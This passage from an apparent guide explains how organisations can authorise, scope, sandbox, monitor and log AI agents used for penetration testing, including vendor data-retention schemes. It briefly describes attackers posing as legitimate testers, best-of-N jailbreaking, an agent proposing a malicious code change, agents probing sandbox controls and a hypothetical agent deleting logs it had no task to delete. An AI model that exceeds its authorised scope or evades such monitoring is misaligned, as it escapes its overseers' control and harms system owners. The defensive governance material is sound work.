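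The client and the testers also disagreed about what the test included. State court officials confirmed they had hired Coalfire but said they hadn't expected forced entry into a building. A description such as "test the security of the courthouse" allows this sort of disagreement, so the permission needs to name the techniques a reasonable owner might object to.

The charges in Iowa came under state law, and the break-in was physical, so the CFAA policy wouldn't have protected the two men even if it had existed in 2019.

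### Hosted systems and bug bounties

Few organisations own every part of the systems they use. A company may write an application, run it on Amazon's servers and send payments through a card processor. It can consent to a test of its own application, but not of the processor's network.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have for years let customers test their own cloud resources without asking for approval each time, under published rules that forbid, for example, attacks that would disrupt other customers. Permission for such a test therefore consists of two documents, the customer's consent and the provider's rules. The deployer should keep a dated copy of the rules, since the provider can change them.

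Permission to attack rented software has to come from the supplier, which runs the program and its servers for many customers at once. The customer usually controls its own data and settings. Some suppliers refuse permission, or offer a separate copy for testing. A deployer should identify any software run by suppliers before the test, because an agent that follows links between systems can easily cross from the customer's property to someone else's.

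In a bug bounty, the owner permits strangers to test its systems under published rules. These list which systems researchers may test, which techniques they may not use and how to report a flaw. Many programmes also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. The promise binds the company that makes it, but its hosting provider or card processor can still complain. Anthropic's approval covers bounty work only within the programme's rules, so a researcher who breaks them also goes beyond that approval.

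The researcher has no signed letter in this case, so the best substitute is a saved, dated copy of the rules in force on the day of the test, with a note of which listed system the researcher tested. If the rules restrict automated scanning, the researcher should ask the company whether an AI agent counts as a scanner, and keep the answer.

### Why a claim in the prompt is not evidence

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were carrying out defensive tests.

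Those statements were false, but a real tester would have typed much the same thing. A log containing the claim shows only that somebody typed it. An honest tester can also be wrong, as the Coalfire testers may have been about the state's authority.

Giving the model an engagement number and a list of permitted systems is still useful. The list shows the model where to work, and the number helps a reviewer find the right file. But the evidence of permission has to exist outside the conversation, and it should come from the owner through a channel that the testers don't control. For instance, a colleague outside the testing team could call the owner on a number from the company directory and confirm the signature. A PDF that the tester uploads to the chat is no better as evidence than a typed sentence, since the tester could have written the PDF.

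### The authorisation record, field by field

The authorisation record links the vendor's approval, the users and the owner's permission to one piece of work. The version below draws on the vendors' terms, the law and the rules of engagement that testers already use, but no vendor or standard prescribes it. A deployer with good rules of engagement can keep them and add the missing fields on a covering page.

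The **vendor approval and tier** field should record the vendor, the account, the approval's reference number and date, the tier, and whether the approval covers internal or client work. The account matters because Anthropic does not carry an approval over from one of a company's accounts to another, and it treats a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organisations. Anthropic may give an applicant a lower tier while it finishes reviewing a request for a higher one, so the tier in force on the day of the test may differ from the tier on the application.

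**Named users and date of grant.** These are the people who may use the model on this engagement and the date the deployer gave each of them access. That date will usually be later than the vendor's approval.

**Target owner and source of authority.** The owner is normally a legal body, such as a company. The source of authority is what allows the person who signs to bind the owner, such as an entry in the company's register of systems, a delegation from the board or a clause in a hosting contract. A job title alone is weak evidence, because the powers of a "head of IT", for example, vary widely between organisations.

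**Assets and exclusions.** The record should list assets by names that a tester and a machine can both recognise, such as server names, network addresses or code repositories. "The payments system" is too vague because it may include a dozen connected services. Anything missing from the list is already out of bounds, but the record should still name exclusions just as specifically, to warn testers about the nearby systems they are most likely to reach by accident. An outright ban on a named database is also more likely to count in a US prosecution than a conditional limit.

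The authorisation record should list each permitted technique that could cause damage or surprise the owner. Permission to look for vulnerabilities does not clearly include permission to exploit them. The AI vendor's bans still apply whatever the owner agrees to.

**Dates and expiry.** The dates set the period and hours of testing. The expiry is when the permission ends, which may be after the testing period if the owner has agreed to a retest. Given the federal policy on automatic withdrawal, a US prosecutor might not treat a test on the day after expiry as a crime, but the owner could still reasonably call it a breach of the agreement. If the owner stops the test early, somebody should record the time of the owner's message.

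The emergency contact has to be reachable throughout testing and able to stop it. The approver signs on behalf of the target's owner and should not be one of the testers. In a small company, one person may have to fill both roles, which is acceptable as long as that person can be reached during testing.

Any change to the scope needs a new version of the authorisation record with a new signature. The deployer should keep the old versions so that a reviewer can see which rules applied at the time of each action. Testers should be able to read the record but not edit it.

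In this invented example, a bank's in-house team of three tests one payment application under engagement number ENG-014. The application is a staging copy, used to try out changes before they go live.

| Field | ENG-014 (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Vendor approval and tier | Anthropic, Red Team Access, internal use; approved 28 October 2026 for the bank's Claude Console organisation; application and terms attached |
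| Named users and date of grant | Helen Ward (lead), Tomasz Nowak, Priya Shah; all granted 30 October 2026 |
| Target owner | The bank |
| Source of authority | Board delegation allowing registered system owners to approve tests; the system register names Daniel Reid as owner of the application |
| Assets | Staging web server PAY-STG-01; staging database PAY-STG-02; the application's source code |
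| Exclusions | All live systems; the card processor's test gateway; real customer data |
| Permitted techniques | Code review, vulnerability scanning, and exploit validation on the two listed servers; code and test output may go to Anthropic |
| Dates | 9 to 18 November 2026, 08:00 to 18:00 London time |
| Emergency contact | Payments duty manager, on call 24 hours a day, who may stop the test |
| Approver | Daniel Reid, head of payments technology; signed 5 November 2026 |
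| Expiry | 18 November 2026, 18:00; no retest without a new version |
| Version | 1.1, replacing 1.0 of 4 November; adds the processor's gateway to the exclusions |

In this example, the head of the testing team could not have approved the test, although she works for the bank that owns the application, because the board gave that power to the registered owner of each system. A routine check of connections led to the change from version 1.0 to 1.1. The staging application sends trial payments to a gateway that belongs to the card processor, and the bank had no right to let anyone attack it. The application also runs on a cloud provider's servers, so the bank would keep a dated copy of that provider's testing rules with the record.

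### The register of users

Each authorisation record covers one engagement, so the deployer also needs a register of everyone who can use the reduced-safeguard model, including people with no test in progress. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules limit access to approved people, and a deployer would find it hard to show that it kept to this limit without a list. Neither company's published rules require a register in this form.

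Each entry in the register should give the person's name, individual account, role and tier, who approved the access, and when it began and ended. If people share an account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them used it. A program or agent with its own credentials also needs an entry, with a named employee who is responsible for it. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account, which makes the register easier to check against the vendor's settings. On Anthropic's Team plan, access to the programme applies to every user, so the register would have to list them all.

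When somebody leaves, the deployer should close their entry and keep it. A reviewer may need to know months later who had access at a particular time, and a list of current users won't show that. The entry should record when the person's job ended and when their access ended. If access ended later, the former employee could have used the model in between. Revoking the login may not end all access if the person created a key that still works or an automated job that still runs.

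A change of role is easier to miss, since the person is still employed and their login still works. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may have access, so the deployer has to remove from the list any tester who moves to another department. If the tester returns, the deployer should open a new entry with a new approval. Comparing the register each month with the vendor's user list and personnel records would catch most mistakes.

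The invented bank's register might look like this on the first day of ENG-014.

| Person (invented) | Role | Access granted | Approved by | Access ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Ward | Lead tester | 30 October 2026 | Head of security | | |
| Tomasz Nowak | Tester | 30 October 2026 | Head of security | | |
| Priya Shah | Tester | 30 October 2026 | Head of security | | |
| Grace Bell | Administrator, no testing | 28 October 2026 | Head of security | | |
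| Owen Price | Tester | 30 October 2026 | Head of security | 6 November 2026, 16:20 | Moved to fraud team, 6 November, 09:00 |

Five people have had access, but only three may work on ENG-014. Grace Bell needs administrator rights to manage the accounts, and she still counts towards the tier's user limit. Owen Price kept his access for seven hours and twenty minutes after he changed jobs. That is probably harmless, but the bank should check whether he used the model during that time.

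## How should an organisation set the limits of what the model may be used for?

"Defensive security" is too vague to limit the use of a restricted model. It could cover both reading a firewall log and breaking into a server to show that it is vulnerable. A tester could justify almost anything with the phrase, and an auditor would have nothing to compare with the usage log, the time-ordered record of who used the model, with which settings and for what, and what the model then did. A limit works better if two people who read the same usage log entry would agree on whether the tester kept to it.

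A use-case boundary is the deployer's written limit on who may use the model, for what purposes, on which systems and for which actions. It should also cover outputs, since an exploit that the model writes can stay dangerous long after the test. These five parts draw on the vendors' terms and on advice from cyber agencies, but neither vendor requires a boundary in this form. OpenAI advises teams to start with a narrow scope, such as one code repository, and to keep that first piece of work easy to review.

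### Five limits that someone can check

The table contrasts weak wording with wording that the invented bank could use for ENG-014.

| Limit | Weak wording | Wording for ENG-014 (invented example) | What an auditor could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Defensive security" | "Find and confirm flaws in the staging payment application for the ENG-014 report. No other project, client work or training." | Sessions labelled ENG-014 with the findings in the report |
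| Systems | "Our test environment" | "PAY-STG-01, PAY-STG-02 and the application's source code. Everything else is out of bounds." | Network records with the asset list |
| Actions | "Avoid damage" | "Follow the action table. If an action is not in it, stop and ask Daniel Reid." | Commands with the table and Reid's approvals |
| Users | "The security team" | "Helen Ward, Tomasz Nowak and Priya Shah, each on their own account. One of them answers for each agent run." | Accounts in the log with the register of users |
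| Outputs | "Keep results confidential" | "Exploit code stays in the ENG-014 folder, which only the three testers can open. Apart from data sent to Anthropic, nothing leaves the bank without the head of security's written approval." | The folder's access list and the approvals |

Purpose is the hardest of the five to check, because nobody can observe it directly. If a session is labelled ENG-014 but deals with code unrelated to payments, a reviewer has reason to ask about it. A tester could still hide private work by using the right label and staying close to the subject.

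Systems are easier to list, but addresses and names can lead an agent to the wrong one. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has drafted an Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard for tools that test with little human direction. Its first requirements include checks on address ranges and on wildcards in domain names. Many networks reuse the same private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, so the address of a staging server in one network may belong to a live server in another. A wildcard covers every name under a domain, including any that point to a supplier's server. The bank should therefore list exact names and addresses, and confirm on the first morning that they still match.

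The limit on users also applies to the agent, so the agent should run under its own entry in the register rather than through a tester's login.

### Which actions need approval?

The people who design or run an AI agent should decide in advance when it needs human approval, and should not leave that decision to the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives this advice. It recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules, and human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, opens an outbound network connection or deletes critical records. It suggests deciding which actions need approval by considering each one's likely impact and whether it can be reversed.

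A tester who reads the list of permitted techniques in the ENG-014 record will still have questions, such as whether the agent may log in with a password it finds in a configuration file. The bank could answer these in a table that Reid signs along with the record.

| Action (invented example) | Allowed | Allowed after Daniel Reid's written approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Read and analyse the application's source code | Nothing further | Open other repositories; change the original code |
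| Validating a flaw | Run an exploit that reads test data or leaves a harmless marker on a listed server | Run an exploit that might crash a listed server | Run an exploit on any other system; set out to make a server unavailable |
| Using found credentials | Note where the credentials are | Log in once to a listed server to see whether they work | Try them anywhere else |
| Moving to another system | Connect to either listed server from the test machine | Use control of PAY-STG-01 to reach PAY-STG-02 | Reach any other system, including the card processor's gateway |
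| Altering or removing data | Create and delete test records labelled ENG-014 | Change other staging records after a backup | Delete a whole table; alter logs; touch real customer data |

Credentials found during a test need particular care because the tester doesn't know what else they give access to. A password from a staging file might also work on a live system. Trying it there would break the bank's exclusion even if the login failed.

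Reid can approve the actions in the third column because they affect only the two servers in his record. Some actions in the last column need a new version of the record, and he has no authority to approve others, such as an attack on the processor's gateway.

A request for approval should show Reid the exact command, the server, the expected effect and how to undo it. "May I continue testing?" does not give him enough to decide on. He should approve one action at a time, and if he doesn't reply, the agent waits. Routine work belongs in the "allowed" column, because a busy manager who gets forty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

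The five countries' agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most penetration testing by agents, which the agencies probably did not intend. *Frontier AI* (2026), published a month later by New Zealand's NCSC, one of those agencies, explains how to use AI to find vulnerabilities safely, ideally by giving it access only to a test or development environment. ENG-014 fits that advice much better than a test of the bank's live payment system would. Testing firms seem cautious too. CREST, which accredits them, found that they use AI mainly for reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and still rely heavily on people for the riskier stages.

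### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Putting the action table in the prompt may help the model stay within the limits, but it can't force the model to. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run agents. It warned them not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or its agent software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The warning applies even more to a deployer with reduced-safeguard access, because the vendor has already relaxed some of those safeguards.

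#### Workspaces and roles

Anthropic doesn't let administrators assign its cyber programme to the default workspace in Claude Console, and OpenAI doesn't let them enable Daybreak for a default project. This keeps reduced safeguards out of the areas where new work usually starts. A workspace or project is a separate area within an account, with its own users, credentials and settings. The bank would create a workspace for ENG-014 and add only the three testers, which enforces the limit on users. This also helps limit what the model is used for, since everything in the workspace should relate to one engagement. It doesn't limit which systems the model can be used on, because an agent in the workspace can send commands to any server its machine can reach.

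In products where staff share a company workspace, the vendors use roles to control who gets reduced safeguards, though roles don't limit what those people do with them. On Claude Enterprise, an owner attaches the access to a custom role, and people with only a built-in role don't get it. OpenAI tells workspace owners to turn Daybreak off for the whole workspace, then turn it on for particular roles. It also tells them to review roles that people get through groups, since someone may have joined a group for another reason. Anthropic suggests giving Defense Access to most of the security team, Red Team Access to the testers, and Specialized Access only to the few whose work the Red Team tier still blocks.

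#### Reduced safeguards off by default

OpenAI also lets a program choose the safeguards for each request by sending a setting of Blue, Red or standard. On one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without the setting gets the standard safeguards. A team could therefore use reduced safeguards to validate an exploit and standard ones to write the report. When people sign in to Codex with an API key, their access depends on the key's project, and they don't get the on-off switch that other Codex users have. Anthropic attaches reduced safeguards to a workspace or role, so the bank would have to write its report in an ordinary workspace to get the same separation.

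Turning off these settings is a poor way to stop a test in an emergency. OpenAI says a change can take about ten minutes to apply in a workspace and up to fifteen in an API project. An agent might also keep running afterwards under the standard safeguards.

#### Short-lived credentials

The agent in ENG-014 uses one set of credentials to reach the model and another to reach the bank's servers. The first set is already short-lived, because the bank's tier rules out API keys. The bank controls the second set, so it could issue server logins each morning that expire at 18:00, when the permitted hours end. It should also close any open sessions then, because a session may outlast the login that started it.

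The bank can also use credentials to enforce approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions, which the agent gets only when it needs them. In ENG-014, the agent would normally have a database account that can read but not write. The bank would issue a second account that could write only after Reid approved a change, and that account would expire after half an hour.

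This protection has a gap specific to security testing, because a penetration test looks for ways round permissions. If the agent finds a flaw that lets it run database commands through the payment application, it can write to the database with the application's permissions, even if its own account can't. Giving the agent short-lived credentials also doesn't limit how long it can use passwords it finds itself. The bank should therefore back up the staging database every morning and check that it can restore the backup.

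The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. Someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A written ban might have prevented this, but the agencies also advise running agents in an isolated environment from which they cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs.

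The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends a blocklist that the agent cannot bypass for destructive commands, such as the one that deletes a database table. This would catch some mistakes, but an agent could empty the same table with a differently worded command, so the organisation would still need a restricted account and a backup.

#### Test environments and outbound network rules

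Network rules are the strongest control on which systems the agent can reach. The NCSC advises organisations to run higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires, and to deny network connections by default where they can. The organisation then lists the connections to allow. For ENG-014, these would be the two staging servers, a copy of the source code and Anthropic's service. The agent could not connect to any other server, even if it misread the table or found a password.

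A list of permitted addresses is too coarse for a service with many functions. In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-hosting site GitHub. A rule that permits all traffic to GitHub so that an agent can download code would also let it propose such a change. The NCSC suggests using proxies designed for the specific service. A proxy between the agent and GitHub could let the agent download code but not submit any. The bank could avoid the problem by copying the code to the test machine beforehand.

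The excluded payment gateway is harder to protect. A rule on the test machine would stop the agent from contacting the gateway directly. But if the agent took control of PAY-STG-01, its commands would run on that server, which has its own connection to the gateway. Even without taking control, the agent might enter malicious text in a payment form that the application then passes to the gateway. The bank should replace the gateway with a dummy for the ten days, or block the staging servers from reaching the real one.

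Anthropic's published rules don't specify what a Red Team customer's outbound network controls must block. OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber gives no guidance on those controls, because it restricts only where requests to the model come from.

A sandbox can fail, and the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. In ENG-014 the payments duty manager has authority to stop the test, so the bank must also give that person a quick way to do it. Cutting off the test machine would not end a program the agent had already started on PAY-STG-01, so the duty manager would also need to be able to isolate the staging servers.

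### Standards for AI-assisted testing

Two testing bodies published standards for this work in 2026. The OWASP draft covers both commercial tools and those a company's own security team has built, so an in-house team like the bank's could use it. It has 173 requirements in eight domains, including 26 on keeping to the agreed scope, 20 on safety controls such as kill switches, and 19 on human oversight. The draft is still at an early stage (version 0.1.0), so a team would do better to treat it as a checklist than as proof of good practice.

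On 28 July, CREST opened applications for an accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing for firms that sell testing, with requirements for how they govern AI and use it in tests. In CREST's announcement, Simpson (2026) reports that 69% of testing providers already use AI and that 85% expect clients to demand more openness about it. CREST says the aim is to assure clients that firms use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". The accreditation is optional, but CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and discipline process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the ten firms in the first cohort. The accreditation is evidence of how a firm generally works, but it doesn't show that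 the firm's agent stayed within scope on a particular client's test, so the client should still ask for the action table and the network rules.

### Storing exploit code

A tester will have one copy of a working exploit on the test machine and another in the conversation with the model, and the vendor may also have a copy. OpenAI suggests that testers check that reduced safeguards are on by asking the model to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and running it only on their own machine. The output rules should cover this exploit too, even though it can be created before any engagement starts.

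The *CHECK Scheme Standard*, which sets rules for firms in the NCSC's UK scheme for approved penetration testers, requires a current Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for every system that holds information about customers' engagements. Certification involves a hands-on technical check. The rule doesn't apply to a bank's internal team, but it is a sensible minimum. The bank might also keep the ENG-014 folder off laptops and delete working exploits once it has fixed the flaws and no longer needs the exploits as evidence.

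Findings can easily leak through requests for technical support. In its troubleshooting guide of August 2026, OpenAI told customers not to send its support staff secrets, exploit targets or other companies' confidential data unless it had specifically asked for them through an approved route. A tester whose request the model has refused may want to paste everything into a support request, so the limit on outputs should explicitly mention these requests.

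### Reporting flaws to maintainers

If the agent finds a flaw in the bank's own code, the testers report it to Reid. But if the flaw is in an open-source library that thousands of other companies use, its maintainers need to know. The bank should decide in advance who may tell them and what the report may reveal about its systems.

Anthropic's policy for flaws that it finds itself is a useful model, although it doesn't bind customers. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30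 days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Shorter deadlines leave attackers less time to find the same flaw, but they also leave volunteer maintainers less time to fix it. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress.

The policy also says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding, and that Anthropic agrees a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Human review takes time, and by 2 November 2026 outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list for open-source software. They judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real. The rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this outside check, and warns that these may include false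 alarms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Cloudflare, which tested Mythos Preview on its own systems, found many false positives, especially in C and C++ code. A deployer should therefore have a person reproduce each flaw before reporting it.

An exploit can still do harm after the flaw it uses has been reported. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by that date, it knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. An exploit from the bank's staging test could keep working against other companies for months.

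A deployer may want to show later that it had found a flaw without revealing the flaw now. Anthropic does this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the details of a finding. Anyone who later receives the details can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one. The hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw. The company takes the date in its list from its own records, and notes that this date can be earlier than the day it published the hash.

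### Sharing findings with other organisations

A deployer's limit on outputs also has to fit its agreement with the vendor. The first Mythos partners' agreements included confidentiality terms. Anthropic told Reuters that the partners had asked for them because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Critics objected that the terms kept warnings within a small group of large companies while smaller organisations stayed exposed.

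Anthropic relaxed the terms in May 2026, generally letting partners say they were in the programme and share best practices, tools and code as well as findings. Partners may share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure norms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

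Anthropic's change removes only the restriction in its own agreements. If a deployer tests a supplier's product at the supplier's invitation, their contract may still require secrecy, and the deployer would then need the supplier's consent to warn other customers. The deployer should ask for an exception for urgent warnings before the test begins, since the supplier may be less willing to agree to one after the deployer finds an embarrassing flaw.

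## Should the vendor or the deployer keep and review the usage records?

Vendors want to keep the prompts and outputs of their strongest models for a while, because some attacks show up only when software compares many requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, can't let a vendor hold that material. In a security test, it may include source code, passwords and unpatched flaws. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards a compromise in which the customer stores the records, the vendor's software scans them, and the customer's staff investigate what it finds.

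The dispute is about zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the vendor does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. The vendor's software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare the request with earlier ones. ZDR binds only the vendor, so the deployer can still keep a full log.

### The case for comparing requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

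Anthropic's example of misuse that is hard to detect from single requests is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect the repetition. A stolen API key is also hard to spot this way, since each request looks like normal work by the key's owner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

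These are good reasons to keep records for some time, but they don't settle who should keep them or for how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires keeping records for exactly 30 days, the period it chose.

The customers' difficulties were partly legal. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. Many companies also have to follow rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The customers generally accepted that a person should review suspicious activity, but they required that person to be one of their own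 staff.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The class includes both the Mythos models and the widely available Fable models. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on before they could use the new models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI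 and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from early September. The exception for flagged content could matter more to a penetration tester than the 30-day rule, because the systems are likely to flag exploit code.

Eligible customers can encrypt the retained data with their own keys, but this doesn't prevent Anthropic from accessing it. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* tells customers who restrict access to the key by network address to allow Anthropic's addresses. Data that Anthropic already holds stays under Anthropic's key.

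Many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic admitted that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

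### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that keeps the customer's content on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

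In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI's staff still can't read the content, but the company may restrict the customer based on that information. The one exception to ZDR is that OpenAI keeps and manually reviews images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

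Even if a vendor's employees cannot see content, the vendor's software has to decrypt it to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this point about both companies and adds that neither had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify content as unsafe. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which covers a different stage, when the model is processing the data. In *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, Faisal (2026) describes prompts and responses that stay encrypted inside isolated hardware that OpenAI can't look into. The company began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November.

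### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but lets the customer hold the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the largest US banks, so the work probably began well before OpenAI's announcement.

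EFS has been in public beta since 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. When it detects something, the customer gets a report called a Safety Case. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data.

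| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
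| What software examines | Prompts and outputs from at least 30 days | Related interactions; OpenAI's preview gives no period | A rolling window of stored traffic, of unstated length |
| What the vendor learns | It can see flagged content | Category and severity of the alert | That there is an alert, with some metadata |
| Can the vendor's staff read content? | Yes, a few approved reviewers | No, apart from the legal exception for images | No |

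In its September announcement, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options. A deployer that has turned on customer-owned storage should therefore check that it has also turned on fully automated review before telling a client that nobody at Anthropic can read the test data.

### Who can use these arrangements now?

As of late November 2026, the 30-day rule applied to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this arrangement as temporary, says the company may withdraw it, and doesn't extend it to Mythos. The usage policy still applies, and classifiers still check requests in real time. A penetration-testing firm that works for clients would apparently not qualify,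 since its work isn't internal.

The 30-day rule doesn't cover other Claude models, such as Opus 5.5, but the cyber programme's separate retention requirement still applies to members without an exemption. Metz reports that EFS covers both Mythos and Fable, but that doesn't establish that a customer with reduced-safeguard access can use EFS. A security team should get written confirmation that it can before sending a client's code to the model.

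EFS also has gaps. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that on the Claude Platform EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the basic interface for sending prompts. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent. A tester who uploads a client's source code as a file may therefore leave a copy with Anthropic.

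ZDR at OpenAI has similar limits. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* notes that files, stored conversations and batches follow other rules, and that an outside service's own policies apply to anything an agent sends it. TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* reports that by late November OpenAI was presenting ZDR with Private Safety Processing as half of a business package called Private Intelligence. OpenAI's August preview didn't mention Daybreak, so its approved security customers should also ask whether ZDR covers their reduced-safeguard work.

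#### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models from several companies through its Bedrock service. Bedrock has offered Fable 5.2 since 9 November, while Mythos 5.2 is available only through Anthropic's verification programmes. Under the 30-day rule, a Bedrock customer has to turn retention on, and the retained data "stays in AWS". A supplier, Amazon, still holds the data, though this may suit a company that already trusts Amazon with its data. With EFS, the customer can keep the data in its own storage within AWS. Amazon runs the safeguards under EFS, and neither Amazon's staff nor Anthropic's can review the content.

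Amazon would then supply the computers, storage and monitoring. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers who rely on one provider for so much still need ways to test whether its controls work (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026).

On 2 December, Amazon and Anthropic offered Claude models inside customers' own data centres, as Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes. A deployer would still need to ask whether the offer includes Mythos and Fable and, if so, who scans the records.

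### The work that custody brings

A company that keeps the records itself also takes over the vendor's job of reviewing alerts, and needs staff to do it. A red team could generate many alerts, because the software flags attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, which is the testers' job. If most alerts concern permitted work, reviewers may start closing them without reading them. Reviewers also have to be available outside office hours, because a stolen key could be used all weekend if nobody reads Friday night's alert until Monday.

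The reviewer then has to decide what counts as misuse. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says that a Safety Case contains the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. A category such as exploit development doesn't show whether the target's owner permitted the work, so the reviewer also needs the transcript and the authorisation record.

The deployer may have trouble reading flagged transcripts. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic. But according to documentation that Exame cites, the stored records are encrypted and the customer's staff can't read them directly. Both accounts can be true if the team looks up the conversation in its own log. A deployer without such a log might receive an alert that it can't investigate, so it should use a harmless test case to check that it can retrieve a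 flagged conversation before it relies on EFS.

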